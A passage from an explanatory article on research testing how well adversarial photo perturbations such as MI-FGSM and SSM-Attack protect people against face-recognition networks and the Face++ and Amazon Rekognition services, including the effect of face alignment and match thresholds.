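MI-FGSM protects almost no photos in a realistic system, although it would appear to protect two in five in a whole-photo test on the newer networks. Including alignment when computing the perturbation raises MI-FGSM's protection rate in the realistic system to nearly half, and SSM-Attack's from about a third to more than four fifths.

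Protection rates varied widely between the newer networks, which the averages don't show. In a separate scoring of the same files, which gave slightly higher averages, ordinary SSM-Attack protected 73.1% of the photos against a small network called MobileFaceNet but only 20.5% against a 100-layer one.

To check that their own alignment code wasn't causing the losses, the researchers also tested with the library's detector, alignment and networks. MI-FGSM still lost between 38 and 55 points. Contrary to their prediction, cropping to the detector's box, as four of the surveyed methods do, gave a larger loss on MobileFaceNet than full alignment did, so its results did not fall between those of the two tests.

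Random rescaling without landmarks recovered about half of the improvement for SSM-Attack on the older networks. Croft and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy. Random resizing and crops from several detectors raised LowKey's success against one unfamiliar detector from 66% to 90%.

### Old surrogates, new recognisers

The results give a rough idea of how well an altered photo protects someone as networks improve. In 2019, Ana could have run MI-FGSM on the four older networks, since the method and the networks already existed. The newer networks were trained on datasets released in 2020 and 2021. On average, they would have identified her in 98% of the photos if she had ignored alignment and in about half if she had accounted for it, without anyone at the company needing to know that she had altered them.

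The share of the loss that comes from the age of her surrogates is harder to estimate. Moving from the older networks to the newer ones lowers SSM-Attack's rate by 51 points without alignment in the computation and by 14 points with it. For MI-FGSM, the corresponding drops are 22.5 and 27.3 points. Some of the underlying rates are so close to 0% or 100% that the differences mean little.

A smaller experiment separates the two causes more clearly. The team computed MI-FGSM perturbations on all four older networks and tested them with aligned faces on the 100-layer newer network, where the perturbations protected 6.0% of 300 photos. Adding one newer network to the surrogates raised this to 23.0%, while including alignment in the computation instead raised it to 60.3%. Doing both raised it to 86.0%. The added network came from the same library as the target, so it may be a better stand-in than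 Ana could find for a company's private network. Up-to-date surrogates still help, but she can use them only for photos she hasn't released yet.

The newer networks are themselves several years old. A company with a more recent network might do better against all of these methods.

### Two commercial services

The researchers also sent about 100 photos altered by each method to Face++ and Amazon Rekognition to test whether the services would match each one to its unaltered original. The first two columns show the share protected against IR152, a model the methods hadn't used as a surrogate when creating the perturbations.

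| Method | IR152, whole photo | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| MI-FGSM, computed with alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| SSM-Attack, computed with alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

The aligned test predicted the Face++ results to within about ten points, while the whole-photo test was off by 59 points for ordinary MI-FGSM. Amazon's system was harder to fool than either test suggested, perhaps because its network differs more from the surrogates.

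The Amazon column uses a match threshold of 80 out of 100, the value in Amazon's documentation. None of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10, so a much lower threshold would still have caused few false matches. At a threshold of 10, the best method protected only 21% of the photos. An operator who cares more about finding people than about avoiding mistakes could therefore undo most of Ana's protection by lowering the threshold.

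These results are still better than those of a 2025 study in which both services matched most photos altered by three older tools. They suggest that commercial recognisers remain vulnerable to small perturbations computed with the right front end, although SSM-Attack can change parts of the face by three times the common budget of 8/255.

### Conditions the tests leave out

Most of the tests compare an altered photo with its own original. This is the hardest comparison for Ana, and she can prevent it by deleting the original. The team therefore also compared the altered photos of 142 celebrities with up to nine other photos of the same person. On the older networks with aligned faces, MI-FGSM protected about 65% of the photos and SSM-Attack 96%. Some of these photos might have gone unmatched without any perturbation, because unaltered photos of the same person don't always match.

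None of these experiments involved searching a large gallery of different people, as a face search engine does. None used an ordinary street-camera picture to search a gallery of altered photos either, which is the situation Fawkes and LowKey were designed for.

The more important omission is a recogniser trained to counter the protection. Nobody had trained the three newer networks on altered photos, and nothing indicates that Face++ or Amazon had prepared for these methods. The 83.9% therefore measures how well the protection transfers to unfamiliar networks that treat Ana's photo like any other. A company that had kept the photo could run SSM-Attack on other people's faces and train its network on the results, as researchers did with Fawkes and LowKey. No one has yet measured how much of the protection would remain after such training.
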